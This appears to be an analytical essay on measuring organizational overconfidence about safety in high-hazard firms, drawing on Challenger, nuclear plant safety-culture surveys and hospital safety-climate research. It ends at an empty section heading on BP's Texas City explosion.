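# Measuring Organizational Overconfidence About Safety in High-Hazard Technology Firms

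## What it means for an organization to overrate its safety

An organization is overconfident about safety when it systematically tends to judge itself safer than the evidence supports. This overconfidence matters most in high-hazard industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, offshore drilling and spaceflight, where one accident can kill many people and years may pass without one. Researchers look for it in questionnaires, accident statistics, records of minor events and investigations of disasters. The question of whether an organization overrates its safety now also arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

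Much of the older research concerns safety culture, the shared values, assumptions and habits that shape how an organization treats danger. Safety climate is narrower. It is what staff currently perceive about the priority given to safety, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. According to the National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter on the offshore oil and gas industry, workers infer the climate from what managers do when production and safety compete, regardless of formal policy. Process safety means preventing rare major accidents such as explosions, rather than everyday injuries such as falls and burns. A refinery can have few injuries but poor process safety, and its managers hear about injuries far more often.

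Overconfidence about safety can last because organizations get little feedback on how safe they are. The National Academies describe this feedback as discontinuous, because accidents and even near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) are rare, and as indirect, because a count of past events may not show how well the system would resist the next hazard. People also have trouble knowing which mistakes they could have made but didn't.

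### Measuring the gap

When a firm understates its yearly probability of a major accident, the difference between the claimed and actual probabilities is a misleading measure of its error if such accidents are rare. Suppose one plant claims a risk of 1 in 100,000 when the actual risk is 1 in 1,000, and another claims 10% when the actual risk is 10.099%. The difference is 0.00099 in both cases, but the first plant's actual risk is 100 times what it claims, while the second's is only about 1% higher than it claims.

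Dividing one risk by the other fixes this, and taking the logarithm of the result makes it easier to handle:

overconfidence = log₁₀ (actual risk ÷ claimed risk)

A firm that describes its danger accurately scores 0, one ten times as dangerous as it claims scores 1, and one a tenth as dangerous as it claims scores −1. The last two scores average to 0. Without the logarithm, the two firms' ratios would be 10 and 0.1, which average to about 5 and would wrongly suggest that the firms are badly overconfident on average.

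Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, simulated many validations of a model for diagnosing blood clots. The ratio of expected to observed cases, ideally 1, was often skewed across studies, and taking its logarithm largely removed the skew. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends reporting such a ratio with a confidence interval. Doctors have thousands of patients to count, but a firm with only one accident gets a very wide interval, and for a firm with none the logarithm of the ratio is undefined.

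A second difficulty is that overconfidence is an error relative to the evidence, and the actual risk may exceed anything the evidence could have shown at the time. Analysts have tried to separate the two for the Space Shuttle. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) drew on a retrospective study that put the risk of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. They then asked what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates accident frequency from the estimated chances of initiating events and component failures, would have shown without the lessons of the two later disasters. Just before the 25th flight, in which Challenger was lost in 1986, the actual risk was about five times what such an assessment would have predicted, a score of 0.7. That gap reflects hazards that even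 careful analysts would have missed or underrated, so only an error beyond it counts against NASA's judgment.

What the evidence supports also depends on how far anyone should trust the calculation itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving a probability of catastrophe really gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the figure a reader needs is:

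P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the reader should believe the risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate, even without finding a mistake in the argument.

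Doubt about the argument behind a very low risk estimate should usually raise the estimate. Ord and colleagues grant that such doubt could just as well lower an ordinary probability, but almost any alternative to one in a billion is larger than one in a billion. A second, independent argument helps because it reduces the chance that every argument has failed. A firm that publishes a tiny risk without allowing for its own fallibility is therefore probably overrating its safety, and an outsider can say so before any accident happens.

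### Three forms of overconfidence

Psychologists long used "overconfidence" for different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated them into overestimation, overplacement and overprecision.

Overestimation is thinking that one's own performance is better than it is, which is what the score defined above measures. For example, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100,000. The retrospective estimate is 1 in 12, so the managers were off by a factor of roughly 8,000, which gives a score of 3.9. A good assessment would also have been off by a factor of five, but that explains very little of the managers' error.

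Overplacement is the unjustified belief that one is better than others. Moore and Healy measure it as how much better a person expects to do than someone else, minus how much better the person actually does. Duckett's *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?* reports that virtually all respondents to a 2012 survey of hospital boards in the Australian state of Victoria rated their service's safety and quality as good as, or better than, the typical one. Nearly all hospitals can be at least typical if most are much alike and a few are very bad, so Duckett overstates slightly in calling this a mathematical impossibility. American evidence avoids the problem by comparing boards' opinions with measured quality. The boards of more than half of low-quality hospitals thought their hospitals were above average, according to The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the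 board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* (2015), which reports work by the health researchers Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein.

Overprecision is excessive certainty that an estimate is right, whether the estimate is too high or too low. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an early attempt to calculate the risk of American nuclear power, shows how this can occur by itself. A review group could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but judged its error bounds "greatly understated", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) reported when it accepted the group's findings. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared that review with the electricity industry's own, concluded that the study's average risk was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bounds too narrow by a factor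 of 13. If that is right, the study overestimated the risk of reactors and was still overprecise.

The distinction matters because one form of overconfidence is poor evidence for another. Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 ten-question quizzes and estimate their scores. People averaged 0.71 on hard quizzes and estimated 1.50, while on easy ones they averaged 8.86 and estimated 8.64. Yet they tended to think they had done worse than others on the hard quizzes and better on the easy ones. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about other people's, so they pull both guesses towards what they expected beforehand, as a perfectly reasonable person would.

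It is unclear how this applies to a chemical plant. Avoiding an explosion this year is "easy" in the sense that plants nearly always manage it, and Moore and Healy cite evidence that individuals tend to overestimate low-probability risks, such as dying in the coming year. Saying that organizations overrate their safety therefore requires evidence beyond the general claim that people are overconfident. A firm's belief that it is safer than its rivals does not provide that evidence.

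### Whose belief counts?

An organization doesn't have a single mind, as a person taking a quiz does, so researchers usually infer what it believes from its official documents, its executives' statements, its staff's opinions and its decisions.

Official documents are the easiest to quote, but parts of the same document can be inconsistent. The group that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study judged that the study's executive summary gave a more favourable impression of reactor risks than the study warranted. The group's chairman told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary but still supported wider use of the study's methods. A researcher who inferred the regulator's belief from the summary would have reached a different answer from one who used the main text.

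The gap between executives and staff can be far wider. Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail. NASA management put it at 1 in 100,000, and engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, who reported to NASA management, estimated 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Opinion also varies among staff. The National Academies note that offshore rigs rely on many contractors, each with its own habits, and that senior executives consistently see a stronger safety culture than middle managers and frontline workers do.

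Decisions are harder to fake than statements. In the Shuttle's boosters, hot gas had eroded rubber seals that were not designed to erode. Officials approved further flights, arguing that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test. They called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman thought the erosion showed that the design had already failed, as if a crack had gone a third of the way through a bridge beam. NASA also loosened its standard for certifying engines. The original rule required sample engines to run without failure for twice the time allowed in flight, but NASA ended up setting the limit for one set of turbine blades at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found a crack.

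A launch approval shows only that the approvers thought the risk was below the level they would tolerate. Spending is also ambiguous, since a firm that declines to buy a safety device may think the danger is small or may expect somebody else to bear the loss. No single source, whether decisions, spending or official claims, should be treated as the organization's belief. Decisions matter most for predicting accidents, while official claims matter most to the neighbours and regulators who rely on them. Researchers should therefore score each source separately and say which one they mean.

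### Dishonesty, accepted risk and bad luck

When a firm understates its risk, overconfidence is only one possible explanation. Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure without choosing between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers.

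A record of what the managers thought in private would settle whether they were dishonest or overconfident. If internal memos put the risk at 1 in 200 while the public statements put it at 1 in 100,000, that would be dishonesty. Overconfidence would be the better explanation if the private and public figures agreed, both were well below what the evidence supported, and the managers held to them after warnings. The two can overlap, since people whose budget depends on a number have reasons to stop examining it.

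An organization can knowingly accept a risk without overrating its safety. It writes down a realistic estimate of the risk, weighs it against the benefits and goes ahead, as test pilots and their employers do. If an accident follows, it doesn't show that the organization misjudged the risk, though people outside may fairly object that they never agreed to it.

A single accident can refute an extreme claim about safety, but it is weak evidence against a moderate one because it could be bad luck. NASA lost a Shuttle on the 25th flight. If the chance of loss had been 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of at least one loss by then would have been about 22%, so the accident does little to discredit that estimate. If the chance on each flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of a loss by then would have been about 1 in 4,000. To show that an organization with a moderate claim is overconfident,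 a researcher needs several cases with errors in the same direction.

### Can an organization know that it is safe?

Sociologists have argued about this since the 1980s. Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory concerns systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee (interactive complexity) and in which trouble spreads before anyone can understand it (tight coupling). Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, and that backup equipment can increase the danger by adding complexity. On this view, a firm running such a system can never fully justify confidence in its own safety, because its analysts cannot imagine every serious accident that could happen.

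High-reliability research began as an optimistic reply. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had good safety records despite obvious dangers, and credited habits such as paying attention to small failures and deferring to the people closest to the work. An organization with these habits might know a good deal about how safe it is, partly because it does not take its safety for granted.

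Cases have not settled the debate between normal accident theory and high reliability theory. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that luck and robust defences explain Scott Sagan's collection of near misses with nuclear weapons equally well. They criticize Perrow for classifying whole industries by complexity and coupling. He puts nuclear weapons in the most dangerous category, although none has ever detonated by accident, and puts refineries, which have many accidents, in a safer one. Perrow conceded that knowledge of accident rates may have influenced his classification. Against high reliability theorists, they argue that air traffic control is not tightly coupled, because its designers deliberately keep aircraft far apart and divide the airspace into separate sectors. They conclude that risk depends on the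 particular design. They also argue that both camps confuse reliability with safety, since a component can do exactly what its designers specified and still contribute to an accident.

That seems right to me as a matter of engineering, but it leaves Perrow's point about knowledge largely intact.

A clean record is weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk had barely fallen over those early flights, because nobody had yet dealt with its main causes. A run of 24 safe flights has about a 12% chance of happening if the risk per flight is 1 in 12, and a 79% chance if it is 1 in 100. NASA's managers could therefore learn very little from those flights about which figure was true.

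### One plant, four estimates

Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would cost $1 billion. The plant's official safety assessment puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000. The chief executive tells investors it is 1 in a million. In an anonymous survey, the operators' median answer is 1 in 500. Last year the managers refused to spend $200,000 a year on a valve that would have halved the risk. Assuming they expected the firm to bear the full loss, the refusal made sense only if they thought the yearly risk was below 1 in 2,500, the level at which halving it would save an expected $200,000 a year.

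Suppose outside engineers examine the plant, and the evidence supports a figure of 1 in 1,000. Using that figure in place of the unknown actual risk gives these scores:

| Source of belief | Yearly risk | Overconfidence score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive's statement | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 |
| Official assessment | 1 in 100,000 | 2.0 |
| Refusal to buy the valve | below 1 in 2,500 | above 0.4 |
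| Operators' median answer | 1 in 500 | −0.3 |

The same plant can appear overconfident by a factor of a thousand or slightly too pessimistic, depending on who is asked. The managers' decision to turn down the valve is also ambiguous evidence of what they believed. If an insurer would pay nine-tenths of the loss, they could have believed the risk was as high as 1 in 250 and still refused the valve to save money. In that case, they knew about the danger and accepted it on other people's behalf.

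## Safety culture surveys and whether they predict accidents

The operators of the imaginary chemical plant gave a yearly probability of an explosion, but researchers who survey real staff about safety rarely ask for one. They ask staff how strongly they agree with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", and average the answers. An average of 5.6 out of 7 isn't a probability, so nobody can compare it with an accident rate to get an overconfidence score.

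Researchers can test a survey's predictive validity, the degree to which a measure taken now forecasts a later outcome, by checking whether workplaces with higher average scores go on to have fewer accidents. A survey can pass this test even in an industry that is badly overconfident. If staff at every plant rated their own plant one point too high, the plants' ranking and the correlation between scores and accidents would stay the same.

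### How researchers build a survey

The widest survey of this kind questioned staff at 63 sites, 97% of the nuclear plants then operating in the United States (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*). Two of the three researchers worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's standards body.

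The researchers started with 110 statements from industry guidance, earlier surveys and expert suggestions. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) or ticked "do not know". The researchers then cut 50, choosing ones that many people had skipped, that correlated weakly with the others or that nearly repeated them. Cutting weakly correlated statements makes a survey more coherent, but it can also remove a question that picks up an unusual danger.

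The researchers chose about 100 people at random from each site's staff list and sent reminders until at least 30 had replied. Of 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. Random selection stops managers from picking the respondents, but if worried employees are less likely to reply, the average score will still be too high.

The next step was factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. In half of the sample, it found nine groups, or factors: management commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, safety communication, personal responsibility, prioritizing safety, and training quality. Results from the other half broadly confirmed these factors.

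Researchers then check internal consistency, usually with Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, for k statements with an average correlation of r between pairs, it is:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Many researchers treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable. Morrow and colleagues got 0.98 for their 60 statements, which requires an average correlation between statements of only about 0.45. Sixty statements with an average correlation of 0.2 would still reach 0.94, so a long survey easily passes 0.7. A high alpha also doesn't show that a survey is accurate, because employees who answered every question according to how much they liked their employer would produce one too.

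A plant's average means little if colleagues disagree with one another as much as they disagree with people at other plants. To check this, researchers use two intraclass correlations. ICC(1) is roughly the share of the variation in individual answers that comes from differences between plants. ICC(2) is the reliability of a plant's average, and it rises with the number of respondents, n:

ICC(2) = n × ICC(1) ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ICC(1))

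Morrow and colleagues report that the overall score and four of the nine factors met their minimum ICC(2) of 0.70. Their variance figures imply an ICC(2) of about 0.73 for the overall score and an ICC(1) of about 0.06, meaning that roughly 94% of the variation was among people at the same plant. Averaging 46 people's answers per plant smooths out most of that disagreement, but with ten respondents per plant the ICC(2) would fall below 0.4.

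Even a reliable average can hide a serious warning. If nine in ten employees at a plant answer 6 and the rest, perhaps the maintenance crew, answer 2, the plant averages 5.6, which is almost the same as the American industry average of 5.61.

### Survey scores and reactor performance

Morrow and colleagues compared each plant's score with 11 measures of poor performance in 2010, the year of the survey, and in 2011. A negative correlation means plants with higher scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

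| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings linked to human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings linked to identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Persistent weaknesses the regulator was worried about | −0.23 | −0.26* |
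| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The later correlations are about as strong as the earlier ones. Five weakened, six strengthened, and the average went from −0.26 to −0.27. Morrow and colleagues say the same-year correlations tended to be stronger, which is true of their regressions, which used all nine factors together to predict each measure, but not of the overall score. The factors explained 48% of the variation in allegations in 2011, but most of the other regressions for that year had no significant results. With only 63 plants, nine columns of random numbers would explain about 15% of the variation on average, so the weaker results are no better than chance.

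A correlation of −0.27 is useful but small. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the lower-scoring of two plants will perform worse about 59% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the survey provided new information. It opened in June 2010, so staff already knew about that spring's shutdowns, and a plant with problems one year may well have them the next. Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the scores predicted performance in 2011 after allowing for performance in 2010. The scores correlated more strongly with later allegations and lost output than with those of the survey year, which suggests staff were not merely reporting old trouble. But each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 either way, so the increases could easily be noise.

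Only one of the 11 measures, the staff accident rate, counts accidents, and it covers injuries at work, not reactor accidents. It had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year, although two of the nine factors did correlate with the accident rate in 2011. This study therefore supports using surveys as a rough guide to how well a plant is run, but data from 63 plants over two years could not have shown whether surveys also indicate how likely a reactor is to melt down.

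### Separate dimensions or one general impression?

Firms often use the scores on separate parts of a survey to decide what to fix. For example, they might retrain supervisors if the leadership score is low. This makes sense only if the parts measure different things.

Researchers don't agree on how many parts safety culture has. In *Assessing safety culture in nuclear power stations*, Lee (2000) asked staff at three stations 120 questions and found 28 factors, compared with nine in the American survey. All but four correlated with at least one of nine measures of accident history. If those measures were independent and Lee used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce such a correlation for about ten of the 28 factors, far fewer than the 24 Lee found. The result shows that attitudes differ with past accidents, but not whether they predict future ones.

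The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposed five dimensions, including "leadership for safety is clear" and "safety is learning driven", and divided them into 37 attributes. López de Castro (2017), in *Safety Culture Assessment in High Reliability Organizations*, shuffled the attributes and asked people to sort them back into the five dimensions. The 290 students, all unfamiliar with the subject, put an average of 13 attributes in the same dimension as the IAEA, when guessing would have given about seven. The 48 experts in organizational behaviour averaged 17. Only one of the experts put "a questioning attitude prevails at all organizational levels" under learning, where the IAEA has it.

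López de Castro then had 468 workers at a Spanish nuclear plant rate their own plant on the same attributes. A model with a single dimension fitted their answers better than the five-dimension model, although the usual statistics for the five dimensions were good, with alpha between 0.83 and 0.92 and an acceptable model fit. The workers seem to have had one general opinion of the plant's safety, which influenced all their ratings.

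The American data give slightly more support for treating the dimensions as separate. Plants' scores for management commitment and decision-making were nearly interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.93. But scores for questioning attitude correlated with allegations at −0.41 and −0.48 in the two years, while scores for training quality barely correlated with them.

The IAEA has since published a Harmonized Safety Culture Model, which lists examples of good behaviour alongside the traits the agency considers important. Outsiders can check behaviour more easily than attitudes, but the new list needs the same kind of testing as the old one. *Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (2019) reports little consensus in the wider field on how best to measure safety climate, including whether each industry needs its own questionnaire. Industrial studies published as recently as 2025 still use different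 questionnaires, with no agreed set of dimensions.

### Do injuries follow poor climate, or the reverse?

Injuries are common enough for researchers to pool many studies in a meta-analysis. Morrow and colleagues cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Christian and others, in which the correlation between an organization's safety climate and its accidents and injuries was −0.39 across six studies. This is weaker evidence that climate predicts injuries than it may seem, because few of the studies behind the meta-analysis followed workplaces over time, and in many studies of this kind researchers compare a survey with injuries that happened before it.

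*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) compared how well past injuries predict safety climate with how well climate predicts later injuries. Past injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with an organization's later climate, based on ten results, and climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, based on 11. Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, and the margins of error overlap widely. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which mixed individuals' scores with group averages, found the opposite pattern, with correlations of −0.22 for past injuries and −0.33 for later ones. The two relationships are probably about equally strong.

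Staff evidently, and reasonably, revise their opinion of a workplace when people get hurt, so the survey is partly a record of recent injuries. Employees at a plant with few injuries but a rising risk of explosion may therefore have little reason to lower their ratings.

Beus and colleagues also found that climate predicted later injuries less well in studies that counted them over longer periods, and the average period was only about nine months. Climate had almost no correlation (−0.08) with later injuries in studies that counted only the more serious ones, compared with −0.24 in studies that included minor ones. The −0.08 figure comes from only two results, so the contrast is suggestive at best, but it's discouraging for anyone hoping to predict disasters from climate surveys.

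Some of the correlation between survey scores and past injuries comes from badly chosen questions. Many surveys ask how dangerous the job is, which Beus and colleagues consider a fact about the work rather than the organization's attitude to safety. Roofers have more injuries than accountants and say their work is more dangerous, even if both have excellent managers. Surveys with more of these questions correlated more strongly with past injuries.

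Questions about managers best predicted injuries. Perceived management commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries and −0.22 with earlier ones. It was the only dimension Beus and colleagues tested for which they could be fairly confident that the relationship had the same direction in nearly all workplaces. For safety climate as a whole, plausible correlations across workplaces ranged from −0.65 to 0.18, so a better climate might go with slightly more injuries in some workplaces.

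Later papers, including *How is safety climate formed?* (He et al., 2019), call safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes. The relationship is robust in that studies keep finding it, but it isn't strong, since a correlation of −0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries.

### Fires, spills and explosions

Injury studies mostly concern slips, cuts and falls. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) examined outcomes closer to process safety. It surveyed 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals, and compared their answers to 12 statements with each site's spills, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after the survey.

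They concluded that safety climate predicts later incidents about as well as it reflects earlier ones, but few of the correlations in their tables are significant. Five of the 144 correlations with later incidents are significant, as are ten of the 144 with earlier incidents. Chance alone would produce about seven in each group.

All five of the forward results involve two statements, about good housekeeping and prompt correction of safety problems. The strongest, a correlation of −0.44 between housekeeping and later small fires, would seldom arise by chance even in 144 attempts. The link is also plausible, because few workers can tell whether a relief valve will open, but they can easily see whether a site is tidy, and a site that leaves rubbish lying around may also neglect its pipes.

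The statements that sound most relevant to a major accident were worse predictors of incidents. Whether operators felt able to shut equipment down when a safety device failed had almost no correlation with any kind of incident. Payne and colleagues suggest this confidence was too widespread at the company for the statement to predict anything, but sites differed on it as much as on any other statement. The most serious incidents, such as those causing over $150,000 of damage, were too rare to analyse.

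### Why a high score is ambiguous

A plant that averages 6.5 out of 7 on a safety culture survey may be very safe, but its staff may instead mistakenly believe that it is safe, or have doubts they are afraid to express.

The standard statistics can't separate these cases, because shared complacency produces consistent answers and close agreement among colleagues, just as shared knowledge would. Fear can do the same if everyone knows which answer the managers want. Morrow and colleagues point out that nobody has established a threshold for a "healthy" score, so even a 6.5 based on honest answers has no agreed meaning. Staff who are good at spotting faults may also rate their plant lower than staff who never look for any.

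Some survey questions tend to get high scores wherever researchers ask them. Hardly anyone disagrees, for example, that they have a duty to raise nuclear safety concerns. In the American survey, personal responsibility averaged 6.54, with little variation, and had little relationship with most measures of performance.

Good personal relationships can also raise a score. A meta-analysis of 136 studies by He and colleagues found that safety climate was most strongly related to how people at work treat one another. A kind supervisor may make a crew safer by encouraging people to speak up, but the crew's ratings could rise even if the equipment is rusting. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* surveyed manufacturing workers twice, a year apart, and found that changes in climate scores did not necessarily match changes in how safely people behaved. A firm's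 score may therefore improve without the firm becoming safer.

Fear is especially hard to detect with a survey. Morrow and colleagues asked staff whether they were afraid to report their own mistakes to a supervisor. Someone who is afraid to report a mistake also has reason to fear answering that question, particularly if senior management has encouraged staff to take part.

Fear can even make a bad survey look valid. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that as many as two-thirds of American workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing bonuses. Managers at a plant where workers are afraid may therefore see few recorded injuries and a high survey score. A study that includes many such plants will find that high scores go with low recorded injury rates, as the theory predicts, even if these plants are the most dangerous.

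### Telling safety from complacency and fear

A better survey would include questions whose answers outsiders can check. Staff could estimate how many safety repairs are overdue, or how often a particular alarm failed last year, and researchers could compare the answers with maintenance records. If employees rate the plant's safety highly but greatly underestimate the backlog, complacency is the more likely explanation for the high ratings.

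Staff should also give probabilities for events common enough to check within a year. Emergency shutdowns would suit nuclear plants, since American sites averaged about one for every 7,000 hours of reactor operation, or most of a year, in 2010. If the staff of 63 plants put the chance of a shutdown in the next year at 20% on average and half of the plants had one, the industry would be overconfident by a factor of 2.5, a score of 0.4. Bad forecasts of shutdowns would be a reason to distrust the staff's judgment of the risk of a meltdown, though good forecasts wouldn't prove that they can judge it.

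Researchers can test whether fear distorts survey answers by comparing what staff say when asked directly with what they say when their individual answers are hidden. In a list experiment, researchers show half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have kept quiet about a safety problem in the past year". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% of staff have kept quiet, although nobody has admitted it individually. If only 10% admit it when asked directly, some staff are not answering the survey frankly.

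The likely results differ for each explanation of a high score:

| Explanation | Checkable facts and forecasts | Open and protected answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plant is safe | Accurate | Similar |
| Staff are complacent | Too favourable | Similar |
| Staff are afraid | More accurate when protected | Less favourable when protected |

List experiments need large samples. If people's counts typically vary by about one statement, 46 respondents at one plant would give a margin of error of nearly 60 percentage points, too wide to be useful. Using all 2,876 respondents in the American survey would reduce it to about seven. The method could therefore detect fear across an industry or a very large company, but not at a single plant or a small AI developer.

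Smaller organizations need evidence besides survey responses. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) combines surveys with documents, interviews, observation and focus groups. Fear can distort what people say in interviews and focus groups, as it can in surveys, and focus groups may make this worse because colleagues are listening. Observation depends less on what people are willing to admit. Gracia i Lerin and Peiró i Silla developed a way to assess safety culture at nuclear plants by watching work meetings, where an observer can see whether anyone challenges a manager and what happens next.

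## Gaps between executives, staff and outside inspectors

A quicker check than observing meetings is to ask two groups in the same organization the same questions and compare their answers. Researchers call the difference a perception gap. If 5% of a plant's managers and 35% of its operators think production pressure leads to corner-cutting, the gap is 30 percentage points, and at least one group may be mistaken. The managers are usually the ones suspected, because they are further from the work and have reasons to believe that their own policies succeed.

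The gap can't confirm that suspicion. If each group's rating is the plant's actual safety plus that group's error, then:

gap = managers' rating − operators' rating = managers' error − operators' error

Subtracting operators' safety ratings from managers' ratings cancels out the plant's actual safety, so the gap measures only the difference between the two groups' errors. On a 100-point scale, a gap of 20 could mean that the operators are right and the managers are 20 points too high, that the managers are right and the operators are 20 points too low, or that the managers are 50 points too high and the operators 30. If both groups are 30 points too high, there is no gap, so agreement isn't evidence of accuracy.

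Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated the probability of a Shuttle engine failure at about 330 times management's figure, so management's overconfidence score must be about 2.5 higher than the engineers', whatever the actual risk. But the scores could be 2.5 for management and 0 for the engineers, or 0 and −2.5. Finding the actual scores requires an estimate of the actual risk.

Two groups can also give different answers that are both accurate. For example, nurses may fear being punished for mistakes while executives don't.

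To decide which group is right, researchers need a third measurement that does not depend on either group's opinion, such as an equipment inspection or a count of patients harmed. They can check whose description the inspection supports in a single organization, or whose ratings better predict where harm occurs across many organizations.

### Senior managers and frontline staff in hospitals

Hospitals suit the second approach because there are many of them and harm to patients is common. In *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* (2008), Sara Singer and colleagues surveyed 18,361 people at 92 hospitals and counted "problematic" answers, meaning those that suggest a poor safety climate. Among senior managers, 12.4% of answers were problematic, compared with 17.6% among frontline staff, according to *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary by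 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Using statistical models, Singer and colleagues estimated the gap at 4.8 percentage points, with supervisors in between.

The size of the gap depended on the question. About 34% of frontline staff feared blame or punishment for a mistake, compared with 19% of senior managers. But about 30% of respondents had encountered unsafe care, and that figure barely differed between the groups, so senior managers seem to have known as well as anyone that unsafe care happened.

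The gap also depended on profession. Among nurses, 19.1% of frontline workers' answers were problematic, compared with 11.5% of senior managers' answers. Among physicians, the figures were 17.0% and 16.1%. The researchers suggest this is because physicians usually continue to treat patients after promotion, while nurses usually stop. If so, a firm could narrow the gap by having its executives spend time doing frontline work. But the study didn't randomly assign managers to bedside work, so those who chose to keep treating patients may differ in other ways from those who didn't.

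AHRQ also reports that hospitals with the widest gaps tended to have the worst safety climates. This is less informative than it sounds, because frontline staff's answers count towards both the gap and the overall score. If 12% of managers' answers were problematic at every hospital, regardless of conditions, a hospital where 30% of frontline answers were problematic would have both a wider gap and a worse overall score than one where 13% were.

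Senior managers usually view safety more positively than frontline staff do, but not on every question. *The Culture of Safety in California Hospitals* found more problematic answers among frontline workers than among senior managers. In *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China*, managers were slightly more positive overall, but 11.4% of their answers about psychological safety (roughly, whether people feel able to speak up) were problematic, compared with 6.5% for nurses and 7.0% for physicians. A later survey, *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*, again found managers the most positive overall, with 7.5% of their answers problematic, compared with 10.2% for physicians.

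Two studies compared senior managers' and frontline staff's survey answers about safety climate with patient outcomes. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* used Patient Safety Indicators, counts of possible safety failures drawn from billing records, at 91 American hospitals. Hospitals whose frontline staff reported a better climate had fewer of these events, but senior managers' answers did not predict them. Hansen, Williams and Singer, in *Perceptions of Hospital Safety Climate and Incidence of Readmission*, found the same pattern at 67 hospitals for readmissions within 30 days.

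These results favour the frontline, but some of the difference could come from the number of people in each group. The 92-hospital survey had about 200 respondents per hospital. Suppose 150 were frontline staff and 20 were senior managers, and that differences between hospitals accounted for 6% of the variation in answers, as differences between plants did in American nuclear power. Random noise would weaken the correlation between managers' average rating and actual harm by about 25%, but the frontline's by only about 5%. Individual managers could therefore know as much as individual nurses, even if their group's average rating correlated less with harm. A significant result for one group and a non-significant result for the other also wouldn't establish that the groups differ.

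The measured gap also depends on who replies. Singer, Meterko and colleagues (2007), who developed the questionnaire, received replies from 51% of the people they approached at 105 hospitals. If discontented nurses reply more often than contented ones, the gap will look wider than it is.

Even if frontline staff are better at telling good hospitals from bad ones, they may still rate every hospital too highly. The two studies support using their views to decide which sites to inspect first, but don't show that their average opinion is well calibrated.

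### BP after the Texas City explosion

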